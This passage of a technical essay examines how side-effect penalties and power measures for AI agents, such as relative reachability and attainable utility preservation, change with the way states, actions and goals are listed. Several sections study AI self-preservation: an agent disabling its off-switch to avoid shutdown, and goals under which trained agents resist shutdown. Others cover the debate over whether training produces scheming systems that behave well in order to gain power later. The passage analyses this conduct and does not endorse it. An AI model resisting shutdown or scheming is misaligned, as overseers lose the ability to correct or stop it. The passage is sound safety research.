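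In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that goals with many more variations than others can distort the measure. They suggest deriving the goals from the model, with every state as a goal, including the present one. This prevents anyone from manipulating the list of goals separately from the model, but it brings back the single-state goals that their earlier footnote warned about. Suppose a person can open any one of seven doors. Ignoring discounting, they have log₂(1 + 7) = 3 bits of power. Recording an unseen coin toss in the state lowers this to 2.17 bits. If the modeller instead adds a state for each door in which the person's hand is on its handle, the person still has only seven doors to choose from, but there are now fifteen attainable states, which give 3.91 bits.

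## Penalties for changing what can be attained

Empowerment and POWER each rate a single position. Two related measures compare the position an action leads to with the one the agent would otherwise be in. Researchers designed them to limit side effects. Suppose a robot is rewarded for carrying a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would also have to think of everything else the robot might ruin. Instead, they can penalise any action that changes what the robot could later achieve.

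### States that become harder to reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty based on which states an agent can still reach. At each step, the agent's total reward is

r − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the agent's state, and s′ is a baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The number β determines how much the penalty counts. A robot should walk around a vase, but it should still break eggs if someone wants an omelette, so the penalty has to be small enough for a large reward to outweigh it. The relative reachability penalty is

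d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach state x from s. It is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach x when it follows the best policy for getting there. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. Without discounting (γ = 1), R is the probability of ever reaching x. The difference R(s′; x) − R(s; x) is how much less reachable x is than in the baseline. Taking the maximum with 0 ignores states that have become easier to reach, and dividing by |S|, the number of states, gives an average.

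Suppose a modeller lists two states, "intact" and "broken", and ignores discounting. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach both states, because it can leave the vase alone or break it. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only "broken". It has lost one state out of two, so the penalty is 1/2.

Now suppose the vase stands on a turntable, and another modeller records which of nine painted patterns faces the door. The robot can turn the vase, so it can switch between the nine intact states. Breaking the vase makes nine of the ten states unreachable, so the penalty is 9/10. If the turntable is stuck, the penalty is 1/10, even though the model has the same ten states, because the robot could reach only the present pattern and "broken" before it broke the vase.

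Splitting the broken state has the opposite effect. If the modeller lists one intact state and nine arrangements of the shards, and the robot can rearrange the shards, breaking the vase makes one of the ten states unattainable, for a penalty of 0.1. If chance determines the arrangement and the robot can't change it, the penalty is 17/90, or about 0.19, because the robot loses the intact vase and also the one-in-nine chance it had of producing each of the other eight arrangements.

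Splitting every state into the same number of states does not change the fraction that an action makes unreachable. If the modeller adds a lamp that the robot can switch on or off whether or not the vase is broken, there are four states instead of two, and breaking the vase makes two of them unreachable instead of one.

Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to reflect the size of the damage. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. But how well relative reachability reflects the damage depends on how the modeller lists the states. If the modeller records separately whether each of a hundred vases is intact, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, and breaking all hundred makes nearly all of them unreachable, so the second penalty is only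 about twice the first. If the modeller records only how many vases are intact, there are 101 states. The penalty is then 1/101 for breaking one vase and 100/101 for breaking all of them, a hundred times as much.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care more about some states than others. Weights can also correct for splits. If "broken" has a weight of 1/2 and each of the nine patterns has a weight of 1/18, the penalty for breaking the vase on the turntable is 1/2 again. But if the turntable is stuck, the penalty with the same weights is only 1/18, so the right weights depend on what the robot can control.

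An action log causes a more serious problem. Once the robot hums, it can no longer reach any history in which it did nothing at that moment. Any action therefore removes every history that begins with inaction, so humming incurs the same penalty as breaking the vase.

### Changes in attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a main reward function R and a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

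PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i after action a, meaning the most discounted reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took the action and then did its best. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, or the "no-op". The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where λ controls the strength of the penalty. SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the attainable utilities after doing nothing, Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), which makes the penalty a fraction of what the agent could otherwise attain.

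The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts increases as well as decreases. Suppose the agent expects someone to switch it off. Disabling the switch would greatly increase its attainable utilities, so a penalty on decreases alone would leave it free to do this.

Relative reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility preservation, with one auxiliary goal for reaching each state and a penalty only for decreases in reachability. Splitting a state in relative reachability amounts to adding auxiliary goals, whereas designers using attainable utility preservation can split states without changing the goals.

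Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, one that rewards an intact vase with 1 and one that rewards a broken vase with 1. Ignoring discounting, the robot can fully attain either goal if it does nothing now, but only the second if it breaks the vase. The penalty is 1 and the scale is 2, so the scaled penalty is 1/2. It remains 1/2 if a modeller lists nine patterns, because neither goal distinguishes between them. The earlier lemma about carrying goals over to a finer description applies here to each Qᵢ separately.

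The result is different if the designers draw a new IID goal over whatever states are on the list. With uniform values, one intact state and one broken state, the average attainable utility is 2/3 if the robot does nothing and 1/2 if it breaks the vase. The loss is 1/6, or 25% of the do-nothing average. Counting nine patterns of the intact vase as separate states raises the do-nothing average to 10/11, and breaking the vase then loses 45% of it. The table assumes that the robot can switch between all the patterns of an intact vase, and between all the arrangements of its shards.

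| States on the list | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, two fixed goals | Attainable utility, many IID goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 intact, 1 broken | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 9 intact, 1 broken | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 intact, 9 broken | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 9 intact, 9 broken | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

These differences can change what the robot does. Suppose the shortcut through the vase is worth an extra 0.2 in reward and λ is 0.67. With IID goals, the penalty is about 0.17 under the first description, so the robot takes the shortcut, and about 0.30 under the second, so it walks around the vase.

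With IID goals and small discounting, the drop in average attainable utility here is a drop in POWER. But the penalty adds up the changes for each goal separately, so gains for some goals don't cancel losses for others. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. Empowerment may not change, because the number of reachable states can stay the same. Suppose doing nothing leads to one state and the swap leads to another. Relative reachability gives the swap a penalty of 1/2, and the average change in attainable utility for uniform IID goals is 1/3. If the modeller splits each state into ten that the agent can choose between, relative reachability still gives 1/2, but the average change falls to about 0.09 because the best of ten sushi states and the best of ten vase states usually have similar values.

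Duplicating an auxiliary goal can also change the scaled penalty, unless the designers duplicate every goal equally often. If they list the goal of an intact vase twice and the goal of a broken vase once, the penalty for breaking the vase rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Doubling the first goal's rewards has the same effect, although it doesn't change which behaviour best serves that goal. With each goal listed once, adding 1 to every reward lowers the penalty from 1/2 to 1/4, because the scale doubles while the loss stays the same. Dividing instead by the penalty for some mild action, an alternative that Turner and colleagues mention, avoids this last problem.

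For any set of non-negative auxiliary goals, the penalty for an action that ends the episode equals the scale, because the agent can't collect any further auxiliary reward. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for such an action therefore nets 1 − λ, however the designers list the states or goals.

### What counts as doing nothing

Listing an ordinary action twice doesn't affect the penalty, because both copies have the same Qᵢ. But the designers also have to choose a no-op, which Krakovna and colleagues define as the action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. If a robot arm is holding a vase, switching it off could make its motors go slack or lock. If they go slack, the vase falls, so the arm is penalized for holding on to the vase but not for dropping it. If they lock, the reverse is true. The arm may be capable of both actions in either case, but the penalty depends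 on which one the designers treat as the no-op.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem with a car on a winding road. The car crashes if the agent does nothing, so a penalty that uses doing nothing as its baseline would not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car. They suggest following the road as a better baseline but admit that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the task.

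The designer also has to choose when the inaction begins. The experiments used small grid worlds and an agent that learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. They covered eight strengths of each penalty, and the results are averages over 20 runs. In one world, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person while the agent walked to a goal. When the baseline was the starting state, both relative reachability and the attainable-utility penalty led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be an irreversible change.

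Comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solved this problem but created another. In a second test environment, the agent got a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. Under most versions of the two penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, because it would have broken if the agent had never acted. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided this when it counted only decreases in reachability, because taking the vase off the belt was reversible and so incurred no penalty.

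Turner and colleagues proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. With this stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. Both penalties then worked in the sushi and vase worlds.

### Cutting an action into smaller steps

A stepwise baseline makes the penalty depend on what counts as one step. Suppose a robot lifts a vase, dusts the shelf and puts the vase back. If this is a single action, the vase ends up where it started and the penalty may be zero. If it is three actions, lifting the vase might lower the attainable utility of "vase on the shelf" from 1 to 0.9, because putting it back takes time. Returning the vase raises the utility to 1 again. Both changes count, for a total of 0.2 before scaling. If doing nothing leaves the attainable utilities unchanged, splitting an action into steps can't lower this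 total, because the sizes of the individual changes add up to at least the size of the overall change.

With scaling, the total penalty depends on how an action is divided into steps, even when every change is in the same direction. Suppose an action lowers the attainable utility of the only auxiliary goal from 1 to 0.5. Counted as one step, it has a scaled penalty of 0.5. Counted as two steps with equal losses, it has a penalty of 0.25/1 + 0.25/0.75, or about 0.58, because the second loss is a larger fraction of what remains. As the number of equal steps grows, the total approaches ln 2, or about 0.69.

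Finer time steps can also shrink the penalty for an effect that the agent could postpone. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent stays on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.996, disabling the switch immediately gives an attainable utility of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing for one step gives 249, because the agent could disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1. If the two steps were merged into one, doing nothing would lead to shutdown, and the penalty would be about 250.

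Their solution is to imagine the agent taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, and to compare the result with doing nothing throughout. The agent stays on in the first case and is off in the second, so the penalty is large. The comparison requires a model that can predict what happens during the wait, and the wait must be long enough for the effect to appear.

The discount rate, γ, has to match the length of a step, too. If a modeller halves the step, a state that was ten steps away becomes twenty steps away, and its reachability at γ = 0.99 falls from 0.90 to 0.82. Setting γ to the square root of 0.99 restores the original value. In the 2019 experiments, a low γ led to large penalties for merely moving around, because the attainable utilities depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings.

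Turner and colleagues reject empowerment as a measure of side effects because they consider it "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". Exact copies of an action don't affect empowerment, but slicing does. For example, over a single action, a robot that can go straight to any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, while one that can only stay put or step in four directions has at most 2.32. Like empowerment, their own penalty is sensitive to slicing, though it avoids the problem that some other measures have with copies.

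### Results in grid worlds and SafeLife

The 2019 paper tested attainable utility preservation in five small grid worlds. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back. The version of attainable utility preservation that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model succeeded in all five. Relative reachability, with its original baseline of never having acted, failed in the off-switch and vase worlds. A version of the attainable-utility penalty that counted only decreases also disabled the off-switch. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their stepwise baseline and counted increases as well as decreases.

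Each auxiliary goal assigned every state a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The default was 30 goals, but five were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the attainable utilities of different goals tend to rise and fall together, since designers might otherwise need an enormous number of random goals to find one that happened to discourage a particular side effect.

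The vase example suggests why a few random goals can be enough to detect damage. If the agent barely discounts future reward, breaking the vase lowers the attainable utility of an IID goal only if the goal's highest-reward state is one with the vase intact. With one intact and one broken state, the probability that this is true of none of five goals is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. With nine patterns for the intact vase and still one broken state, it is 1 in 100,000. With one intact state and nine arrangements of the shards, it is 59%. The success of five random goals therefore depends partly on how the states of the grid world were listed, although pushing a crate into a corner makes many states unreachable under most natural lists.

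Krakovna and colleagues also tested a crate world, where the simpler penalty for being unable to return to the baseline state failed with every baseline. The agent could push the crate to the right and later push it back, but it would then be on the other side of the crate. The agent therefore couldn't return to the exact starting state whichever way it pushed, and the penalty was at its maximum. Merging states that differed only in the agent's position would have corrected the penalty, because pushing the crate to the right would then have been reversible, while pushing it into the corner would not.

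In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die according to simple rules. They said that both methods needed further research before either could work in large, changing environments. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and SafeLife has billions of states.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) adapted attainable utility preservation to SafeLife using a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers then trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it, to reduce each screen to one number. That number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain, then 3.9 million steps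 learning the main task with the penalty.

The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which the main reward ignored. In a task where new yellow cells kept appearing at random, the agent with the penalty earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% as many side effects. In three tasks without these random cells, it caused about 28%, 63% and 75% as many side effects as the ordinary agent. When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

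Here the autoencoder determined which screens the auxiliary goal could distinguish. Turner and colleagues also tried an auxiliary goal that was a random weighted sum of the pixels in a smaller version of the screen. It roughly halved side effects in the task with random yellow cells but reduced them only slightly in the other tasks, so the way the goal was generated mattered. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, although adding goals had reduced side effects in the grid worlds. They could not explain this difference.

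Turner's later objection to treating rewards as goals applies to these penalties too, since an agent trained with such a penalty need not have the goal of keeping its attainable utilities unchanged. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty for language-model agents by replacing attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers, so an overseer listed twice counts twice.

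## Goals that treat similar outcomes alike

In most of the examples so far, the modeller gave every outcome a value independent of the others. Two benches in the same garden could then differ in value as much as a bench and a library. Commenters on Gallow's draft objected that an agent should value similar worlds similarly. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow calls his assumption a "very natural way to spread probabilities" over desires, and he replied to the commenters that anyone who rejects it should say which distribution to use instead. That is a fair request, and a simple answer is a distribution in which the values of similar outcomes are correlated.

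### Two benches with correlated values

In the garden example, the left-hand door leads to two benches, and the right-hand door leads to the kitchen and library. The value of each place follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The values of the kitchen and library are independent, but the values of the two benches have correlation ρ. When ρ = 0, the benches' values are also independent, and when ρ = 1, they are always equal.

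Call the four values L₁, L₂, R₁ and R₂. The first bench is best if L₁ − L₂, L₁ − R₁ and L₁ − R₂ are all positive. The first of these differences has a variance of 2(1 − ρ), and the other two each have a variance of 2. The covariance of L₁ − L₂ with either of the others is 1 − ρ, so their correlation is

(1 − ρ)/√(2(1 − ρ) × 2) = √(1 − ρ)/2.

The correlation between L₁ − R₁ and L₁ − R₂ is 1/2. A classical formula, which David published in 1953 and which *On the 100% Rule of Linear Programming* (2026) applies to a different problem, gives the probability that three normal variables with mean 0 are all positive:

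1/8 + (1/4π)(arcsin r₁₂ + arcsin r₁₃ + arcsin r₂₃),

where the r's are the three correlations. Since arcsin(1/2) = π/6, the first bench is best with probability 1/6 + (1/2π) · arcsin(√(1 − ρ)/2). The second bench is just as likely to be best, so going left is optimal with probability

1/3 + (1/π) · arcsin(√(1 − ρ)/2).

When the agent hardly discounts the future, its POWER after going left is the average value of the better bench, √((1 − ρ)/π). After going right, its POWER is always 0.56.

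| Correlation between the benches | Probability that left is optimal | POWER after going left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 38% | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 35% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 33% | 0 |

With independent values, a second bench raises the probability from 1/3 to 1/2 however alike the benches are. With correlated values, its effect falls smoothly to zero as the benches become more alike. At a correlation of 0.99, the second bench still has about a tenth of its full effect, because the typical difference between the benches' values shrinks only with the square root of 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

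Correlation also makes Gallow's choice between small and grand worlds a matter of degree. The diner's coin toss between soup and stew was best for about 30% of goals if "soup by chance" was a separate world with an independent value, and for none if it was the same world as "soup". If the correlation between the ordered dish and the same dish by chance is 0.9, the coin toss is best for about 13% of goals. Gallow's theorem guarantees each of three acts at least 25% in a grand-world decision, but it requires independent values, so the guarantee doesn't apply here. His result that any two acts are equally likely to be the better of the two still holds, because any set of values is still as likely as its reverse.

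Splitting an outcome by chance also changes the probabilities less when goals treat similar outcomes alike. When a modeller recorded the suit of a card turned over with the tea, the probability that tea was best fell from 37% to 30%. If the values of the four tea outcomes, one for each suit, have correlations of 0.9 with each other, the probability falls only to 36%, and tea is still the option most likely to be best.

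However, a modeller can still outweigh a correlation by listing enough near-copies. One can think of each bench's value as the sum of a part that all the benches share and a part of its own:

√ρ · (garden) + √(1 − ρ) · (this bench).

The agent can't choose the value of the shared part, but it can pick the bench whose own part is highest. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, 17 benches are enough to give the left more POWER than the right, but with a correlation of 0.99 it takes tens of millions.

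This growth comes from assuming that each new bench is equally unlike all the others. Suppose instead that the seats lie along a path, and that the seat at angle θ has the value

A cos θ + B sin θ,

where A and B are independent standard normal values. The correlation between two seats is then the cosine of the angle between them. If the ends of the path are 60° apart, their correlation is 0.5, and a modeller who lists only the two ends finds that left is optimal with probability 44.8%. A modeller who lists every point along the path gets 45.1%. The extra seats add almost nothing because their values lie so close to those of their neighbours.

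Here the number of seats listed barely matters, but the modeller has to decide how quickly similarity fades along the path. If the ends were 10° apart instead of 60°, left would be optimal with probability 35%, and if they were 90° apart, 51%. This seems better than relying on the count, since people can argue about how similar two benches are and even test it by offering the agent a choice, although the map of the garden doesn't determine the answer.

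### Goals built from features

The garden formula values each bench by adding a value for being in the garden to a value for being that particular bench. Turner has studied goals of this kind because people usually base rewards on observable features, such as points for touchdowns in football. Turner points out that specifying an independent value for each state would be practically impossible in a world with a trillion states.

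In Turner's first example, an agent starts in the middle of a small grid. On the left it can stay on a square marked with a triangle or on a blank one. On the right it can stay on a circle, a star or a blank square. The three squares on the right contain only one complete copy of the two on the left, so the theorem about copies guarantees that going right is at least as good as going left for only 1/2 of each orbit. If the goal instead assigns a weight to each shape and nothing to blank squares, the right has two shapes to choose from and the left has one. The right then contains two copies of the left, so the guaranteed share rises to 2/3.

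Features can also weaken a tendency. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", each with its own weight, half of the goals favour being alive and half favour being dead, even if goals over individual states favoured survival by 1,000 to 1. The same is true of the stop/go machine when the modeller records only whether it has stopped.

Repeating a feature also affects which outcome is likely to be worth most. Suppose the three shapes have independent normal weights, so that each is worth most with probability 1/3. If the modeller lists "triangle" and "has three corners" as separate features with separate weights, the triangle's value becomes the sum of two draws and varies more, which raises its probability of being worth most to 37%. Adding more synonyms would raise this probability further, but never above 50%. Splitting the triangle into squares that the agent can choose between, by contrast,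 could bring it as close to 100% as the modeller liked.

Turner also gives an example where the theorem about copies no longer applies. The features are an agent's coordinates, x and y. Going left lets the agent finish at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and going right lets it finish at (1, 0) or (1, 1). Swapping the two coordinates doesn't turn the left-hand points into right-hand ones. If both coordinates have a weight of −1, the agent goes left, and swapping the weights changes nothing because they are equal. Reversing the signs of both weights does turn every goal that favours left into one that favours right, so the two directions are equally likely if positive and negative weights are equally plausible. If designers would use only positive weights, the agent always goes right.

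Turner's general result makes this dependence explicit. Let D be the set of plausible goals, and suppose that the options B contain n copies of the options A, given by the shufflings φ₁, …, φₙ. The bound of n/(n + 1) in favour of B still holds if

φᵢ · u is in D for every i, whenever u is in D and favours A.

Shuffling any plausible goal that favours A must produce another plausible goal. Different shufflings must also produce different goals, as in the original theorem.

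This closure condition explains why "stop" and "go" have equal odds only with an action log. The earlier argument relies on swapping the values of matching histories, and every swapped goal is in D if goals may depend on the log. If goals may depend only on the screen, all eight histories after "stop" must have the same value. The swap usually gives them different values, which puts the new goal outside D.

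Turner applies the condition to the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources an agent holds at the end. If any weight is positive, a capable agent gathers that resource and tries to survive, but if all the weights are negative, it throws its resources away and has no reason to avoid losing. A commenter objected that an agent with a large stock to dispose of might attack its opponent to prevent interference. Turner agreed that this could happen in a different game, but not in one where players start with little.

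Here, too, the list of features affects the result. If each weight is independently as likely to be positive as negative, the probability that at least one of two weights is positive is 3/4. Dividing the same resources into ten kinds instead of two raises it to 1,023/1,024. Restricting the plausible goals also narrows the conclusion. As Tarsney notes, a result that needs substantial assumptions about final goals gives only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals.

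### Merging states that no goal tells apart

A modeller can also merge states if they count the same under every plausible goal and the difference between them does not affect what happens later. Computer scientists call such states bisimilar, meaning that they give the same reward and that each action is equally likely to lead from either state to any given group of bisimilar states. In an example from *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019), a robot washing dirty dishes in a room can treat two views of the room as the same if they differ only in the wallpaper.

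An MDP homomorphism merges actions as well as states. It maps the original model onto a smaller one with the same rewards and probabilities of moving between groups of states. Its main property, described in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023), is that each state's optimal value stays the same. The stop/go machine's second 0 button merges with the first, and "sit on the left bench" merges with "sit on the right bench" if the goals give both benches the same value. A program that picked at random from the merged list would no longer favour an action merely because it appeared twice in the original list.

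How many states can be merged depends on how they are grouped at the start. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that takes any initial grouping of the states and divides it only as far as necessary to make the groups behave consistently. Suppose the stop/go machine has a complete action log. If the modeller first groups its final states by the last screen, three final groups remain. Grouping them by the whole sequence of screens leaves nine, and keeping every history separate leaves sixteen. These three starting groupings give the three different probabilities of "go" found earlier.

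The modeller can't choose the starting groups from the transitions alone. If all the states start in a single group, every action leads from that group back to itself, so the algorithm never splits it. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same danger for programs that learn a simplified model without rewards, because they can predict the future perfectly by representing every state as 0. If the modeller instead allows every possible goal over states, any two states differ in value under some goal, so none can be merged.

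A model merged for one goal may therefore be useless for another. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) gives the example of a robot that learns to open door A. Its merged model leaves out door B, so the robot can't use that model to open door B later. The paper's method instead keeps every variable the robot can control. In the garden, this would probably remove the birds but keep the benches, which would eliminate many chance splits and leave the chosen splits unchanged.

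Exact merging is also sensitive to tiny differences in value. If the modeller merges three benches and then draws an IID value for each remaining place, left is optimal with probability 1/3. But if even one plausible goal gives the benches values that differ by a millionth of a point, they must stay separate, and drawing new values raises the probability to 3/5. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) notes this sensitivity and describes a graded alternative, the bisimulation metric. The distance between two states is the difference in their rewards plus a distance between the states likely to follow. Two benches that differ by a millionth of a point are then very close together. But the metric starts from a reward function, as *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, so someone who doesn't know the agent's goal can't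 use it to work out which outcomes the goal treats as similar.

### Goals that fit the training

An agent's training might narrow down the plausible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They call these the training-compatible goals and assume that training is equally likely to produce any of them.

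They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It can't reach any state it visited in training from there, so shuffling the rewards of the unfamiliar states doesn't change how well a goal fits the training. The closure condition therefore holds. The agent gets the shutdown reward only once, but it can keep returning to some of the other states. Krakovna and Kramar require a discount rate close enough to 1 that repeated visits to such a state count for more than one visit, even after discounting. If shutdown is optimal for some goal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can revisit makes shutdown a worse choice than carrying on. With n such states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals.

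This n is again a count of states. If the agent has one place to carry on, the guarantee is 1/2, and dividing that place into nine that the agent can choose between raises it to 9/10. In this model, however, the guarantee can be far below the true figure. Suppose there is only one place, rewards are IID and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99. Staying there is worth 100 times its reward, so shutdown is better only if the shutdown reward is more than 100 times the reward for staying, which has a probability of 1/200. The agent therefore avoids shutdown for 99.5% of goals without any splitting.

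Two modelling choices produce that figure. If the agent collected the shutdown reward at every step, as in the models of Turner and colleagues, the probability would be 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if the agent collected that reward only once but rewards were equally likely to be positive or negative, because the agent would often do better to leave a state with negative rewards. Krakovna and Kramar would like future work to relax some of their assumptions, including the assumption that rewards are non-negative.

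The assumption that training picks a goal at random is harder to defend. One of their examples is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the training levels. The agent learned to run to the end and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" are both training-compatible, but so is any goal that gives arbitrary rewards to unfamiliar levels. If training picked from all of these with equal probability, adding training examples would not help predict what the agent does in levels it hadn't seen. But a commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out that moving the coin in about 2% of training levels was enough to make the agent go for it.

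Goals built from features fit this evidence better. "Coin" and "end of the level" mean the same thing in familiar and unfamiliar levels, so a few examples can show which of them matters. But such goals can violate the closure condition. If the agent's training included being switched off, and its goal gives being off a single weight, then changing the value of shutdown in the new situation also changes it in the old ones. The shuffled goal may then not fit the training, so the guarantee of n/(n + 1) no longer holds.

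### Indifference and the ways of dividing goals

Picking from a list with equal probabilities applies the principle of indifference, under which we treat possibilities as equally likely unless we have a reason to favour some of them. Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues against this principle. It responds to an argument in Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith argued that a very wide range of goals could motivate scheming, while a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn high rewards, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

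Belrose and Pope object that the principle gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. It works for the six faces of a die because manufacturers make dice to land on each face equally often. But it implies that dice should often balance on their corners if one applies it to all the angles at which a die could come to rest. It also gives every event a probability of 50% if one divides the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't happen".

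*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. If an equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle with its corners on the circle, the probability that a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. Each method is uniform over something different, so "a random chord" is ambiguous unless the method is specified, and "a random goal" is ambiguous in the same way.

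A commenter replied that almost any way of dividing up the possible goals makes friendly ones rare, unless someone builds friendliness into the division. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and answered that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Even if the commenter is right about friendly goals, the reply doesn't apply to the two doors, because ordinary descriptions of the garden disagree about which door most goals favour.

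Carlsmith defended a looser kind of counting with the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. Knowing nothing else, Carlsmith would give a hefty probability to Bob having chosen a Chinese one. Most people would probably agree, but the probability depends on how the options are divided. It is 91% if we count restaurants and 33% if we count cuisines. Counting restaurants makes sense if Bob walks into whatever is nearby, and counting cuisines makes sense if he picks a cuisine first. The number of restaurants is evidence only because we have some idea of how people choose them.

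The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying indifference only to the more fundamental of two variables, the one that explains the other. Belrose and Pope don't accept this rule, but they argue that it wouldn't save Carlsmith's argument anyway, because an AI system's goals summarise its behaviour and don't explain it. Carlsmith finds this hard to reconcile with how people behave, since they buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there. But even if goals explain behaviour, something in training explains the goals, so Huemer's rule would move the uniform distribution from the goals to whatever produces them.

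### Simplicity and the choice of language

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, defended counting arguments by changing what they count. He agreed that counting functions wrongly predicts that networks will fail on new examples, and proposed counting the programs that compute those functions instead. Among programs that are 10 bits long, a rule that needs only 4 bits leaves the other 6 free, so 2⁶ = 64 programs follow it. Only two programs follow a rule that needs 9 bits. The simpler rule is 32 times as common, the same ratio as halving a rule's probability for every extra bit. Another reply to Belrose and Pope accordingly called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". A third commenter asked what counting still adds once simplicity provides the weights.

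Weighting goals by simplicity limits the effect of splitting outcomes, because a longer list of outcomes requires longer names. Suppose every goal is to be in one particular place. In one language, naming a room takes 2 bits, and a third bit shows whether further detail follows. "Garden", "kitchen" and "library" each take 3 bits, so each has a weight of 1/8. If naming one of three benches in the garden takes another 2 bits, each bench has a weight of 1/32. The goals that favour going left then have a total weight of 1/8 + 3/32 = 7/32, against 8/32 for those that favour going right, so left is optimal with probability 7/15, or 47%. This probability can't exceed 50% however many benches the modeller lists, because their total weight can't exceed 1/8.

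Another language might have a separate name for each bench, as short as "kitchen". With five equally short names, left would have a probability of 3/5, the same as with IID values. A translator of fixed length can convert programs from any general-purpose programming language to any other, so a goal's weight can differ between two languages only by a limited factor. But if the translator takes 20 bits, that factor is about a million, which is too large to determine whether the probability should be 47% or 60%.

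Carlsmith complains that discussions of this topic are often vague about what simplicity means and how training favours it. Belrose and Pope suspect that the idea is circular. A short description makes a goal likely only if the language gives short descriptions to likely goals, and in that case "simple" just means "likely". *Counting arguments in AI safety* also expresses doubt that there is a single best way to encode goals, but admits that some encodings look weirder than others.

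For a trained network, the relevant language would be its parameters. Turner also thinks parameters are a better basis for counting than functions. A co-author of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* accepts counting over parameters if it uses the random values from which engineers actually start training. He or she wouldn't call this a counting argument, because the probabilities come from a real process rather than from indifference. Hubinger would also be happy to count over parameters, but he doesn't think anyone understands them well enough yet.

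## Comparing power without counting

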